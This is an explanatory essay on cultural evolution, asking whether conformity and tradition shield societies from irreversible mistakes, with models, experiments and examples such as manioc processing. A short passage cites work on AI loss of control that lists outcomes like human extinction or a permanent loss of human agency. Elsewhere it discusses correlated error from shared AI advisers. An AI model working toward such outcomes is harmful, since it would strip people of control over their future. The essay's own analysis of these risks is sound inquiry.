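# Do conformity and tradition protect societies from irreversible mistakes, and does AI weaken that protection?

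## The claim that copying others keeps societies safe

People learn most of what they do from others, including their language, their customs, and roughly how they cook and marry. Researchers in cultural evolution, the study of how beliefs and practices spread and change, have long asked why humans copy so much and how copying affects their societies. One answer is that copying protects societies from catastrophe. Most new ideas are worse than the practices they would replace, and a few are ruinous. People who copy their neighbours seldom act on new ideas, so they miss some improvements but avoid most disasters. On a stronger version of the claim, humanity as a whole has been safer because its many societies resisted change and held on to different practices.

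AI makes the claim matter in practice. If people in many countries take advice from the same few AI systems, or use AI tools to reach agreement faster, copying their neighbours may no longer slow change within societies or keep societies different from one another.

*Conformist transmission* means copying the most common behaviour more often than its share of the population alone would predict. Henrich and Boyd (1998), in *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, give the example of a practice that 60% of a population follows. If every newcomer copies one person picked at random, about 60% of the next generation will follow it too. Under conformist transmission the figure rises to, say, 65%, and then keeps rising. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* explains that random copiers also end up with the majority 60% of the time, so only siding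 with it more often than that counts as conformist. Uniform behaviour does not prove that anybody copied, either. In the model behind *The illusion of conformity*, groups came to look conformist although each individual learned alone, by trial and error, how to balance competition against the danger of predators.

*Tradition* is behaviour that people keep because earlier generations practised it, whether or not anyone can explain it. Tradition and conformity usually occur together, but a conformist population can quickly adopt a new fashion, and one family can keep a tradition that all its neighbours have dropped. *Exploration* means trying a behaviour or policy whose results nobody yet knows, at some risk of loss.

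Henrich and Boyd argue that the parts of a way of life accumulate and come to fit one another, so that once a society has reached a local optimum, an arrangement that no small change improves, most new ideas do harm. In their example, European shipbuilders began with a heavy keel and Chinese shipbuilders with flat-bottomed rafts stiffened by bulkheads. Each group then spent centuries developing the carpentry, seamanship and timber trade that suited its design. When the two met, neither adopted the other's hull. Many people think the Chinese design was better, but a European yard that switched would have faced years of risk and clumsy work.

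That reasoning holds only near an optimum, and only while conditions stay the same. It also doesn't estimate how many novelties are ruinous rather than merely worse, and the claim about catastrophe depends on that number. Henrich and Boyd themselves describe an improvement that failed to spread for reasons other than danger. People in coastal New Guinea have probably seen feathered arrows for centuries, yet the practice has not spread, even though feathering makes an arrow better and a maker could get there in small steps.

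### Two forager bands

*Beware Boldly Going Together*, a parable by the economist Robin Hanson, illustrates the danger of novelty. A band of foragers has always followed one kind of herd along its yearly route. Then someone notices a different animal, which turns out to be tastier, easier to catch and more numerous. A few of the band switch to the new herd, then more, until only a handful still follow the old one. The new herd changes its route and enters country that the elders hardly know, then turns north and joins others of its kind. The land gets harsher, but there is plenty of meat, so the band keeps going. Eventually the animals reach a steep, mile-high mountain range, which their goat-like feet let them climb in a day. The band would need weeks to climb it, even if it left its weakest quarter behind, and most of its members die.

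Nobody in the story is stupid. At every step the evidence favoured going on, and the fatal fact came out only when the way back was too long. Hanson's moral is about this lag: a large change can look good for years before anyone learns that it was a mistake. Hanson reads the band as humanity, searching a space of possible cultures. A few centuries ago people had traditions that they could be fairly sure suited their circumstances. They then remade those traditions in pursuit of economic growth, and may have wandered too far to return. (The parable belongs to a wider account of "cultural drift", on which Hanson (2026) was still writing in October.)

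This story is an odd argument for copying, though, because the latecomers die by following the early switchers. Presumably only the few who stayed behind survive, and the title rightly emphasizes the danger of going *together*.

A reader answered under the post with an equally neat story, in which the band listens to its elders, ignores the tastier animals and hunts a shrinking herd until none are left, and then the band dies out too. The reader added that the surroundings change whether or not people do, and that there may be nothing safe to go back to. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made much the same point about regulation in 1988. Reason's *The Luddites' Veto* quotes his argument that a "lack of change may itself be dangerous" because it gives up chances to reduce existing hazards.

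Models suggest that conformity can either help a population or endanger it. Tooby objected to Boyd's earlier work, arguing that conformity strong enough to preserve differences between groups would also keep out useful new behaviour. Just after a sudden change in the environment, the right behaviour is rare, so conformists avoid it. Henrich and Boyd replied with simulations in which conditions varied over time as well as from place to place, and conformist learning still evolved under a broad range of settings. But *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors* (Manning, Thompson and Morgan, 2024) describes a result by Whitehead and Richerson in which the strength of conformity can evolve without limit. Conformity then grows stronger in every stable period, until a change arrives to which the population cannot adapt. Such populations tend towards extinction.

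Which of the two parables applies depends on how fast the surroundings change and how rigid conformity has become in the meantime. Another of Hanson's readers proposed a compromise: test the new herd while keeping up the old one. This requires a band large enough to split, or several bands.

### Protection from one's own reasoning

The claim also has a version about individuals, which has circulated on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality. Someone who reasons their way to a radical conclusion may have made a mistake. A strong pull to do what everybody else does will probably keep them from ever acting on it, so the pull is more useful to people who reason badly.

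*Reason as memetic immune disorder* (Phil Goetz, 2009) applies this idea to cultures. Goetz argues that every culture carries dangerous ideas, along with blind spots that stop people from acting on them. People who grow up in a religion learn which commandments everyone quietly ignores. New converts haven't learned this, and some try to obey them all. Goetz recalled missionaries' stories of converts who refused to let women teach them, or who decided that everyone in the village must confess all their sins against everyone else. Careful reasoning can put people raised in a culture in the same position as converts, because it removes their blind spots but leaves the dangerous ideas.

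The evidence here is anecdotal, and a commenter offered a more ordinary explanation, that changing one's religion as an adult already takes zeal. Conformity can also preserve serious errors. In Goetz's own example, Americans who believed that all people are equal had such large blind spots that for generations the belief did not move them to free their slaves. *A principled conservative impulse*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly objects that a blind conformist would have been an enthusiastic Nazi in 1930s Germany and an apologist for slavery in the American South. Copying the neighbours guards a person only against errors the neighbours do not share, so it can make individuals safer without protecting their society from an error that everyone shares.

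### Losses to one society and losses to everyone

An *irreversible mistake* is a choice whose damage is beyond repair by the time anyone notices it. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) illustrate how this differs from a recoverable mistake with a truck that skids on a wet road. The driver may regain control, slow down and still arrive, or may die in a crash.

Whether a mistake is irreversible is separate from how many people it affects. The deaths in Hanson's mountains are irreversible, but other bands survive elsewhere. Industrial chlorofluorocarbons thinned the ozone layer worldwide, but governments agreed to ban them and the layer has been gradually recovering. The worst mistakes are both irreversible and worldwide. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists three such outcomes: human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilization, or a permanent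 loss of meaningful human agency.

Chin and colleagues use the Titanic to illustrate how a partial loss becomes a total one. With four flooded compartments the ship would have stayed afloat, and probably have sailed on to New York, but the iceberg opened five. Societies will make terrible mistakes, and the claim about copying is most interesting as a claim about what stops one society's mistake from spreading to all the others, as bulkheads stop water from spreading through a ship.

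### Filtering, separation and delay

The claim conflates three effects that work differently and can fail separately. *Filtering* means people adopt few new practices. *Separation* means groups keep different practices, so a bad one doesn't reach everyone. *Delay* means a practice spreads slowly enough for its harm to show before the remaining groups adopt it.

A hypothetical example shows how separation and filtering protect societies differently. If each of ten societies has a one-in-ten chance of adopting a ruinous policy, one will be ruined on average. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten adopt it is one in ten billion. If they all follow a single adviser, the average loss is still one society, but there is a one-in-ten chance of losing all ten. Separation therefore makes total ruin nearly impossible without reducing the expected damage. If filtering halves each society's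 chance of adopting the policy, the average loss also halves, but ten societies that share an adviser still have a one-in-twenty chance of all being ruined.

To see the effect of delay, suppose that all ten groups will adopt the policy in turn unless something warns them, and that the harm takes twenty years to appear. If they adopt it five years apart, four have done so by the time the harm appears, and six can still decide against it. If they adopt it one year apart, all ten have done so within the first decade. The second case is *synchronized adoption*, in which many groups adopt the same policy before any of them has seen its results.

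*The role of conformity in opinion dynamics modelling with multiple social circles* (2024) reports from earlier research that conformism can slow the spread of an innovation that starts out rare, and can make it die out. But this filter responds only to how common a practice is, so it stops useful innovations as well as harmful ones. It also doesn't reliably favour caution, though the claim often treats conformity and caution as the same thing. *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* describes experiments in which 585 people made repeated choices and learned from the results. Many leaned towards playing too safe, and conformist influence moved the groups towards risks that were worth taking.

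AI would weaken filtering if it made untested options look normal, or gave people the confidence to act on an unusual idea when none of their neighbours were doing so. AI advice that favoured common practice would strengthen filtering.

It is hard to explain how neighbouring societies stay different, because their people mix. Henrich and Boyd imagine two societies with different ideas of a proper bride price, where one person in twenty takes their view from the other society. If people copy at random, the difference shrinks every generation until it disappears. Conformist transmission counteracts this by pulling each group back towards its own majority. Differences do last between real societies, such as the Nuer and the Dinka, who lived side by side in southern Sudan with the same technology. The Dinka kept about nine cows to each bull, while the Nuer kept two. Force can also end such differences,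 as it did after 1820, when the Nuer conquered Dinka land and many of the conquered adopted Nuer practices.

Manning and colleagues doubt that conformity alone can keep groups different. In their model, each person estimates the group's typical behaviour from a sample of its members, then combines that estimate with a slight leaning shared by people in every group. Conformity narrows the spread around a group's average without moving the average. The shared leaning moves the average a little each round, until all the groups behave alike on average. Differences unrelated to the environment last when groups reward members who follow local norms or punish those who break them, which Manning and colleagues call norm reinforcement. If they are right, copying contributes less to keeping groups different than the claim supposes, and enforcement contributes more.

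Their model also suggests a way for AI to wear separation down. An adviser that people consult in every country could act as another shared leaning, and even a small one would be enough, given time, wherever societies did not enforce their own norms against it. Chin and colleagues write that civilization has drawn its resilience from many peoples and institutions that fail for unrelated reasons. They argue that if these groups hand their decisions to a few similar models, scattered mistakes will give way to *correlated error*, in which different advisers or deciders are wrong on the same questions. They cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88% of the market for business access to language models by late 2025. But this concentration would undermine separation only if the models went wrong on the same questions and the people in charge followed them. *Group Selection as a Safeguard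 Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated population to explore a slower danger, that reliance on generative AI may reduce the variety of human culture until innovation slows. A less varied world would also have fewer old traditions to return to.

Chin and colleagues observe that humanity has mostly changed its goals slowly. Critics fault the United Nations and treaty makers for the same slowness, but the four researchers think it "may be a feature rather than a bug". Delay helps only if the harm appears between early and late adoption, and the late adopters see it, believe it and can still turn back. Hanson's foragers had plenty of time, but it didn't help them because the mountains came into view after nearly everyone had moved.

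AI can speed up both adoption and the detection of harm. Tools that speed up agreement would shorten the time between one adopter and the next, but Chin and colleagues also point to forecasting and detection tools that could warn institutions of trouble before it arrives. The outcome depends on which speeds up more. Among the ten imaginary societies, if adoption and detection both become twice as fast, the number that have committed themselves when the harm shows is still four. If only adoption becomes twice as fast, that number is eight.

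## How copying the majority blocks or speeds a new behaviour

Conformity filters out new behaviour because it works against whatever is rare. A simple model makes this precise and shows when conformity will spread a new behaviour instead.

In a simple model of a large population, everyone either keeps an old behaviour or has adopted a new one, and p is the share of adopters. In each period, such as a month or a generation, everyone meets one other person at random and may switch to that person's behaviour. Nothing changes when two people who behave alike meet. The chance that someone is a non-adopter who meets an adopter is p(1 − p), and the chance of the reverse is the same. The new behaviour therefore spreads if non-adopters in these mixed meetings are more likely to switch than adopters are, and p rises each period by p(1 − p) times the difference between the two chances of switching.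 Henrich (2001) used this equation in *Cultural Transmission and the Diffusion of Innovations* to study how new practices spread, and geneticists and epidemiologists use it too.

Two influences determine the difference. One is *payoff bias*, the tendency to copy behaviour that appears to be doing better. Let b stand for the new behaviour's apparent advantage. If b is 0.1 and nobody conforms, a non-adopter in a mixed meeting is ten percentage points more likely to switch than an adopter is. The other influence is conformity, whose strength D runs from 0 to 1. It contributes D(2p − 1), which is negative while adopters are a minority, zero when they are exactly half, and positive once they are a majority. Next period's share of adopters is then

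p + p(1 − p)[b + D(2p − 1)]

In Henrich's version, the more weight people give to how common a behaviour is, the less they give to everything else, so a rare behaviour cannot spread once conformity has more than half the weight. The form above keeps the two influences separate, which simplifies the arithmetic.

### The adoption threshold

The *adoption threshold* is the share of adopters below which a new behaviour dies out and above which it spreads. At the threshold, the two influences cancel out, so the square bracket equals zero. Setting b + D(2p − 1) = 0 gives 2p − 1 = −b/D, so p = (D − b)/(2D).

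If D = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the threshold is 0.2/0.6, or one third. When 10% of people have adopted the behaviour, conformity contributes 0.3 × (−0.8) = −0.24 and the apparent advantage adds 0.1, which leaves −0.14. Multiplying by 0.1 × 0.9 gives a loss of about 1.3 percentage points, so the share falls to 8.7%. After five periods it is below 5%, although the new behaviour has looked better than the old one throughout. If the share starts at 40%, conformity contributes only −0.06, the sum is 0.04, and the share rises to 41%.

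Conformity slows the new behaviour without stopping it when between one third and one half of people have adopted it, and speeds it up once more than half have. Starting from 40%, adoption takes seven periods to pass 50% and only eleven more to pass 90%. Without conformity, the same rise would take about 26 periods instead of 18. Conformity therefore gives the protection that comes from delay only while adopters are a minority. Once they are a majority, it shortens the time in which the remaining people could learn from the adopters' misfortunes. When 77% have adopted, the share grows by 4.6 percentage points a period, compared with 1.8 if people attended to payoffs alone.

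The threshold also moves with the apparent advantage. With conformity held at 0.3, the formula gives these values:

| Apparent advantage of the new behaviour (b) | Adoption threshold |
|---|---|
| 0.3 or more | None; it spreads from any start |
| 0.2 | 17% |
| 0.1 | 33% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −0.1 | 67% |
| −0.2 | 83% |
| −0.3 or less | It never spreads |

The rows with negative numbers show that copying the majority can keep a society from turning back after a mistake. Suppose that 95% of people have adopted a behaviour by the time its harm shows, and that its apparent advantage, b, then drops from 0.1 to −0.1. The old behaviour now looks better, but adoption of the new one keeps rising because 95% is far above the new threshold of 67%. People would begin to go back only if b fell below −0.27. The formula favours the more common behaviour, whether old or new, and after a successful change that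 is the new one.

### Does anything really spread this way?

Henrich's evidence comes from the shape of adoption curves. Researchers have done more than 3,000 studies of how innovations spread, including fertilizer, bottle-feeding and new ways of teaching mathematics. In most of them, adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, forming an S-shaped curve. Henrich showed that if people learned only from their own trials, adoption would instead grow fastest at the very beginning. That pattern appears occasionally, for instance in the spread of the antibiotic tetracycline among doctors who had little contact with colleagues.

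An S-shaped adoption curve is evidence of copying, but payoff bias alone also produces one. A long, slow start is better evidence of conformity. In two Iowa farming communities, hybrid corn took nine years to reach 20% of farmers and only six more to reach 99%. Under payoff bias alone, with a constant advantage, growth from 1% to 20% should take about half as long as growth from 20% to 99%. In Iowa, the first stage took one and a half times as long as the second. Conformity would explain this, but so would improvements in the seed or a falling price.

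The corn example also reveals a difficulty, because every new behaviour begins with too few people to reach any meaningful threshold. A population of strict conformists would therefore never change. In Henrich's full model, some people try things out for themselves whatever their neighbours do, which adds a few adopters at a time. Clustering also helps a behaviour spread, because adopters can pass the threshold locally. In the worked example, a hundred adopters scattered among a thousand people are only 10% of anyone's acquaintances, and their number dwindles. If the same hundred live in a village of two hundred that keeps mostly to itself, they are half the village, well above the threshold of one third.

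A push from outside can also carry a behaviour past the threshold. Governments and other organizations sometimes pay people to adopt an innovation until enough have done so for it to spread without help. Henrich calls this "pump-priming" and reports that practitioners often put the critical share at 20 to 30% of potential adopters. The payments often work, though not always. In the worked example, a campaign could stop after raising adoption from 10% to 34%, and conformity would drive much of the remaining spread. A law can produce the same jump overnight, and perhaps so could an AI tool that helped a scattered minority switch on the same day. A population in which conformity strongly resists gradual change can therefore still have little protection against coordinated change.

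### Good novelties and late harm

The filter responds to how successful a behaviour appears, which may have little to do with its eventual results. Henrich's b includes anything that makes a practice attractive to copy. Cooking oil spreads even through remote villages without advertising, because people like fatty food. Americans will wear a cologne because Michael Jordan wears it, although it did not help him win at basketball.

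The gap widens when harm is delayed. Henrich and Boyd note that anyone who touches the radiator cap of an overheated engine learns at once not to do it again, but hardly anyone could work out from personal experience that long exposure to the sun causes skin cancer twenty or thirty years later. When a new behaviour's harm is delayed like this, the formula includes its benefits but not its harm.

In a population with D = 0.3, conformity would eliminate a modest, safe improvement with an apparent advantage of 0.1 if only 5% of people had tried it. A novelty with large, immediate gains worth 0.4 has no threshold, so it would spread from the first adopter even if it caused a disaster forty years later. The new herd in Hanson's parable was of this second kind, and only very strong conformity would have kept the foragers away from it.

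Whether conformity prevents catastrophes therefore depends on how good ruinous new practices look at first. If they look no better than other new practices, a population that rejects most new things will reject most of the ruinous ones, along with many improvements. If they look unusually good, people will adopt them despite conformity while still rejecting harmless changes. Henrich's curves do not show which is true, because they describe only practices that spread and leave out any ruinous ones that conformity stopped.

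### Why people came to copy majorities

The usual explanation for why people conform, even if conformity blocks improvements, is that a majority is often right. Boyd and Richerson's 1985 model, as Henrich and Boyd summarize it, has two habitats that reward different behaviour. Learning makes the better behaviour common in each habitat, while migrants keep bringing in behaviour that suits the other one. Someone who follows the majority is therefore less likely to copy a migrant than someone who copies a random neighbour.

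Copying the majority helps as long as most people already have the better behaviour. If 80% of the neighbours have it, a person who copies one of them at random picks up the better behaviour 80% of the time, and a person who follows the majority among three random neighbours does so about 90% of the time. But if only 30% have it, following the majority lowers the chance from 30% to about 22%.

Henrich and Boyd ran their simulations of changing habitats under 152 sets of conditions, each for 300,000 generations. Nearly everyone began by learning alone, and genes for copying and for conformity could spread if their carriers survived better. When the environment had a 2% chance of changing in each generation, about two-thirds of learning became social and conformity rose almost to its maximum strength. When the chance was 30%, only about a fifth of learning was social, yet conformity stayed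 above 80% of its maximum because copying the majority was still the best way to copy. Conformity evolved less strongly without migration, because nearly everyone in a settled group already behaved correctly, so copying any neighbour worked about as well as copying the majority.

People who can see the results of a behaviour can do better by copying success than by copying the majority. *Model 19*, an online tutorial on simulating cultural evolution, compares conformists with payoff copiers, who look at three people and adopt the better behaviour if any of them shows it. When 30% of the population has the better behaviour, a payoff copier finds it about 66% of the time. In the tutorial's demonstration, payoff copiers had an average fitness of 1.85 after one round of learning, compared with 1.62 for conformists and 1.65 for people who copied at random. However, these payoff copiers always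 recognize the better behaviour, which nobody can do when the harm has yet to appear. They would be the first to adopt a practice that benefits people now and ruins them later, while conformists would at least hold back for as long as most of their neighbours did.

None of these models gives a reason to think that conformity evolved because it protected whole populations. In the models, selection favours individuals who do a little better than others in the same population. The threat is an environment that changes regardless of what people do, and a wrong choice lowers one individual's chance of survival. No behaviour in the models can destroy the group. Henrich and Boyd's simulations may well explain why people conform, but any protection from collective ruin would be a side effect. Natural selection could also have produced conformity that helps individuals but leaves their society less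 able to cope with a crisis.

### Rogers' paradox

Copying saves effort because it relies on someone else to find out what works. *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (Rogers 1988) showed that this reliance can cancel the whole benefit of copying to a population. Rogers begins with rats, which try unfamiliar foods and sometimes eat poison. A rat that copied its elders' diet would run less risk but miss out on new foods. Rogers then invents an animal, the snerdwump, whose world is always in one of two states, each rewarding a different behaviour. Some snerdwumps make the effort to find out which state the world is in, while others copy a random member of the previous generation.

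Rogers illustrates the result with an example in which the right behaviour gives a fitness of 2 and the wrong one a fitness of 0. Learning which is right reduces fitness by 0.9, so a snerdwump that learns for itself always ends up with 1.1. In each generation there is an 80% chance of an upheaval, after which either state is equally likely. The first copier in this population copies someone who was right a generation ago. There is a 20% chance that no upheaval has happened since and the behaviour is still right; otherwise it is right half the time. The copier's average fitness is therefore 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, which beats 1.1, so copiers multiply. They then increasingly copy one another, their information gets older, and their average fitness falls. When about 56% of the population copies, copiers also average 1.1 and their share stops growing. The population as a whole then averages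 1.1, the same as it would without any copying.

This is *Rogers' paradox*. Each copier avoids the risk of testing for itself, but a population of copiers has fewer members who test anything. This weakens the intuitive argument that copying keeps all rats safe because it helps a single rat avoid poison.

Two populations with the same average fitness can run very different risks of a terrible year. In Rogers' example, individual learners have a fitness of 1.1 in every generation. A copier has a fitness of either 2 or 0, and because all the copiers live in the same world, many of them get 0 in the same generation. Rogers was asking whether culture must be adaptive and had no need to consider these swings, but for a claim about ruin they matter at least as much as the average.

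People have spread across the planet by learning from one another, so the model must leave out something important. Jędrzejewski and Hernández (2024), in *Symmetric conformity functions make decision-making processes independent of the distribution of learning*, describe several attempts to fix it. Letting copiers choose to copy the fittest individuals, or only those who learn for themselves, did not remove the paradox. Letting individuals change how they learn to suit the circumstances sometimes removed it. In one such fix, which *Model 19* takes as its starting point, "critical learners" copy first and then experiment for themselves if the copied behaviour turns out to be wrong. They outcompete both pure copiers and pure individual learners, but only if they find out in time that the behaviour is wrong. If the harm appeared late, they would carry on like everyone else.

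*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) adds an AI system to the model. The simulated population has 1,000 people, and the best behaviour changes in about one step out of a hundred. People who have the right behaviour survive each step with a probability of 93%, and the rest with 85%. Learning alone succeeds about 63% of the time, after a penalty for learning this way. When everyone learns alone, the measure of how well the population has adapted settles at 0.58. It settles at the same level when people can copy one another without penalty, and when they can also consult, without penalty, an AI system that has learned from the whole population. The result was also the same when using the AI carried a smaller penalty than copying people, or was more reliable.

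The AI system in this simulation passes on what people already do and tests nothing itself. The result would not apply to a system that ran its own experiments, because such a system would add new information, as individual learners do. For systems that only repeat common practice, Collins and colleagues give a reason to doubt that easily available advice will make a society wiser, even if every person who takes it does better than they would have alone.

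### Majorities and risk in the laboratory

The formula assumes that people respond to the size of a majority. Muthukrishna, Morgan and Henrich (2016) tested this assumption in *The when and who of social learning and conformist transmission*. They recruited 101 people, mostly students, and kept the 74 who passed two attention checks. In the first experiment, participants saw two to six lines on a screen for three seconds and tried to choose the longest. They then saw what the others in their group of 5 to 11 had actually chosen, and answered again. Only the second answer earned money, up to a dollar a round.

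After people saw the others' choices, a little over 10% of answers changed with two lines and almost 30% with six. With two lines, 75% of the group had to choose a line before a participant was as likely as not to choose it too, but 50% was enough with four lines and 35% with six. Nakahashi, Wakano and Henrich (2012), in *Adaptive Social Learning Strategies in Temporally and Spatially Varying Environments*, had predicted this kind of pattern. When there are two options, chance gives each of them half the choices, so a share of 51% is weak evidence that people have a reason for their choice. When there are ten, chance gives each of them a tenth, so 51% is strong evidence.

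In the first experiment, 97% of participants showed some conformist bias, as did at least 85% in a second experiment that offered only two lines. Participants who scored higher on an intelligence test changed their answers less often. But conformity, as distinct from the amount of copying, was strongest among the lowest and highest scorers. Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest that the highest scorers copied strategically, when they were unsure. Cultural background, prestige and personality did not reliably predict copying or conformity.

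The finding about the number of options may matter most for the filter. The formula has only two behaviours, so a new one always faces a united majority. When people are already split among many ways of doing something, a new way can become the most common with a modest share and then benefit from conformity well before it reaches 50%. A society with one firm custom would therefore have a better filter than a society with six weakly held ones. Researchers still dispute the exact shape of people's response, however. Jędrzejewski and Hernández note that McElreath and colleagues described several rules of thumb for learning from others, and that these lead to different curves. In some, a 70% majority for the new behaviour influences people exactly as much as a 70% majority for the old one, as in the formula here. In others, the influence is unequal, and the threshold would shift.

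The experiments in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* are more relevant to caution than those using a line on a screen, which poses no danger. In them, 185 people working alone and 400 in groups of two to eight chose repeatedly between safe and risky options. In three of the four tasks, a risky option paid more on average than the safe ones, and in the fourth it paid less.

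People who learn by trial and error tend to become too cautious in such tasks because of the hot stove effect. Someone who has bad luck with the risky option avoids it from then on, and so never discovers that it gives good results on average. People who overrate the risky option soon correct the mistake, because they keep choosing it and seeing the results.

Seeing other people's choices weakened this effect, and it can do so even when most of the group plays safe. For example, a disappointed participant might choose the safe option 95% of the time if left alone, and seven of ten companions might choose it too. Even if the participant exaggerates that majority, as a conformist does, copying the group would lead to the safe option only about 84% of the time. If copying has a quarter of the weight in the decision, the participant will try the risky option in 7.6% of rounds instead of 5%. Some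 of those extra tries go well, so more people stay with the risky option and the safe majority shrinks. If most people come to choose the risky option, conformity begins to favour it.

The experimental results went in the direction this account predicts. In all four tasks, group members who gave more weight to others' choices took more risks. This was to their advantage in three tasks but lost them money in the fourth, although simulations based on the participants' behaviour suggested that the shift towards risk was smaller there. The effects were modest, because copying influenced fewer than one decision in five, and most people remained too cautious. In the underlying model, stronger conformity could also trap a group in whichever option it happened to start with, much as in an *information cascade*, where people copy earlier choices and ignore their own evidence.

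Conformity pulls people towards the group, so it makes those who are more timid than the group bolder. The formula leaves out this effect because it does not include people whose private fears make them more cautious than the majority. Whether conformity restrains a society from a rash policy therefore depends on whether its decision-makers are bolder or more timid than their peers. The evidence is weaker than the number of participants suggests. In the reviews eLife published with *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, one reviewer called it a major limitation that so little social learning had taken place. Another asked whether participants copied others because they thought the others knew something or because they liked to be in step with them. The study's design makes it impossible to distinguish these motives, which could have different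 effects when the stakes are high.

The larger problem is that participants benefited from going back to the risky option after a disappointing result, which had cost them part of a small payment. Suppose the option paid well but carried a 1% chance, each time, of ending the game and wiping out all earnings. Someone who tried it ten times would have a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Someone who chose it 150 times, the number of rounds in the study's main simulations, would have only a 22% chance of lasting to the end. Encouraging people to try again, which helped them in the experiment, would then ruin most of them. No ethical experiment can offer a ruinous option, and few last long enough for a rare or late disaster to show. In the simulated tasks, one person's choice also never changed another's payoff, and nobody could punish others for deviating, whereas a government's policy affects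 everyone under it and often their neighbours too.

People sometimes have little information to base a decision on besides what others choose. In *Social conformity is a heuristic when individual risky decision-making is disrupted*, Orloff, Chung and colleagues (2024) studied people who had lost part of their ability to judge risks. Ten had damage to the insula and six to the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, two brain regions that are active when people weigh gambles. They and 28 people without such damage chose between a safer and a riskier gamble, sometimes alone and sometimes after seeing what two other players had chosen.

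The patients' decisions fitted a standard model of risk preference less well than the comparison group's when they chose alone. They were also more likely to follow the other players' choices when they could see them, regardless of what the gambles offered. Across all 44 participants, those whose solitary choices fitted the model worst tended to follow others most, with a correlation of 0.52. Following others did not make them generally more cautious, since it meant taking the safe gamble when both other players had taken it and the risky one when both had taken that.

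Sixteen patients are a small sample, and brain damage is very different from ordinary uncertainty. But Orloff and colleagues suggest that healthy people who face unfamiliar options may be in a similar position, and earlier experiments on perception had found that people copy more when they are unsure. If so, conformity is strongest where nobody has experience, as with radical new policies. It would discourage a hesitant government from adopting such a policy while its neighbours abstained and encourage it to do so once they had adopted it, even though the neighbours might know no more about the outcome than it did.

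## What tradition knows that its followers cannot explain

A government that copies its neighbours may be copying people who know no more than it does. There is more reason to copy old customs, because they may preserve the results of trials that nobody now remembers. The people who keep a custom often can't say what those results were. *Causal opacity* means that people who follow a practice don't know why it works. If opaque customs protect people from slow and hidden harm, tradition offers a protection that conformity can't, since conformity responds only to how common a practice is.

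### Manioc, nardoo and maize

Manioc, or cassava, is a starchy root that grows well even in poor tropical soil. Its bitter varieties contain compounds that release cyanide, which helps protect them from insects. The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reprints Henrich's account of how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon make the root safe to eat. They scrape, grate and wash it to separate the liquid from the starch and fibre. They boil the liquid into a drink, but leave the starch and fibre to stand two more days before baking them. The work takes about a quarter of their day.

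Henrich imagines a Tukanoan mother who wonders which steps in preparing bitter manioc she could drop. She finds that boiling alone removes the bitter taste, and nobody in her family has stomach trouble afterwards. She reasonably concludes that the other steps are unnecessary, and skipping them gives her hours more for her children. But boiled manioc still contains enough cyanide to poison people slowly. Years or decades later her family develops goitres, nerve damage or paralysis of the legs, and by then nobody has much reason to blame the cooking. She couldn't have learned from her neighbours' illnesses either, because the full method works and hardly anyone around her has ever had cyanide poisoning.

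One family would be too small a sample to reveal the harm, even if it came quickly. Suppose, with invented figures, that the shortcut raises each person's risk of illness from 2% to 10%. A family of five that takes the shortcut still has a 59% chance of staying healthy. In a village of 200 people, the shortcut would lead to about 20 cases, compared with about 4 under the longer method. If people tend to copy healthier households, the longer method will spread, even if nobody has heard of cyanide. This payoff bias doesn't weed out practices with late harms within a few years, but it can over several generations, provided that some households take the shortcut and become ill while others use the longer method.

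*Culturing Belief* (Levy, 2022) gives a modern example of harm that comes late and only to some people. For decades, many people doubted that smoking caused cancer because they knew of heavy smokers who had lived to old age.

Levy also recounts the Burke and Wills expedition, which set out in 1860 to cross Australia. When its members ran low on food, the local Yandruwandha people gave them cakes made from a plant called nardoo. The explorers apparently disliked depending on people they considered inferior, so they refused further help and made their own cakes. They ground the seeds, mixed the powder with water and baked it, not knowing that the Yandruwandha roasted the seeds first, which removes toxins. The explorers' cakes did not nourish them properly, and only one man, who accepted help again, survived. They were already short of food, so the missing step was probably not the only cause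 of the deaths. Experimenting would hardly have saved them, because a starving man can't easily tell whether his food is bad or he has too little of it.

The history of maize suggests that a custom can protect whole populations that can't explain it. Indigenous Americans cooked maize with wood ash, lime or ground seashells, and when ethnographers asked why, they often answered only "it is our custom". The Spanish brought the crop to Europe without the custom. Pellagra, a disease that begins in the skin and can end in dementia and death, then spread among people in Italy, Spain and later the southern United States who lived mainly on maize. Doctors soon connected the disease with maize but suspected contamination, and researchers didn't trace it to a deficient diet until the 1910s. Maize contains niacin, a vitamin, in a form that the body can't absorb until something alkaline, such as ash,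 releases it. Educated people took centuries to discover what the custom did, even though they knew which food was responsible.

Children seem well prepared to learn customs of this kind. In one experiment that Levy describes, an adult used a rake with its tines down to pull sweets within reach, and many slipped through. Chimpanzees turned the rake over and got more sweets, while children tended to copy the adult exactly. Children copy selectively, though. After watching an adult switch on a light with her head, many used their heads too, but far fewer did if her hands had been full. Adults also copy pointless steps, except when they hear that the demonstrator is a beginner. Changing the demonstrated method got the chimpanzees more sweets, but doing the same when learning to cook manioc would be dangerous.

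A group can lose such knowledge in a few years. In the 1820s an epidemic seems to have killed many of the older Polar Inuit, and the skills of making kayaks and snow houses died with them. The survivors had related skills and strong reasons to reinvent the lost ones, but they could not, and their numbers fell for decades. Around 1862 they relearned the skills from another group, which still had them because it had lived apart and escaped the epidemic.

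### Chesterton's fence

Edmund Burke defended tradition in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) by arguing that each person's own stock of reason is small, and that people do better to draw on what nations have built up over the ages. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Fatal Conceit* (1988) that useful customs spread without anyone choosing them for their effects, because groups whose customs happened to serve them well grew, and other people joined or imitated them.

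The writer G. K. Chesterton turned the idea into a rule in *The Thing* (1929). A reformer who sees no use for a fence across a road must not remove it. Once he has found out what the fence is for, he may ask again.

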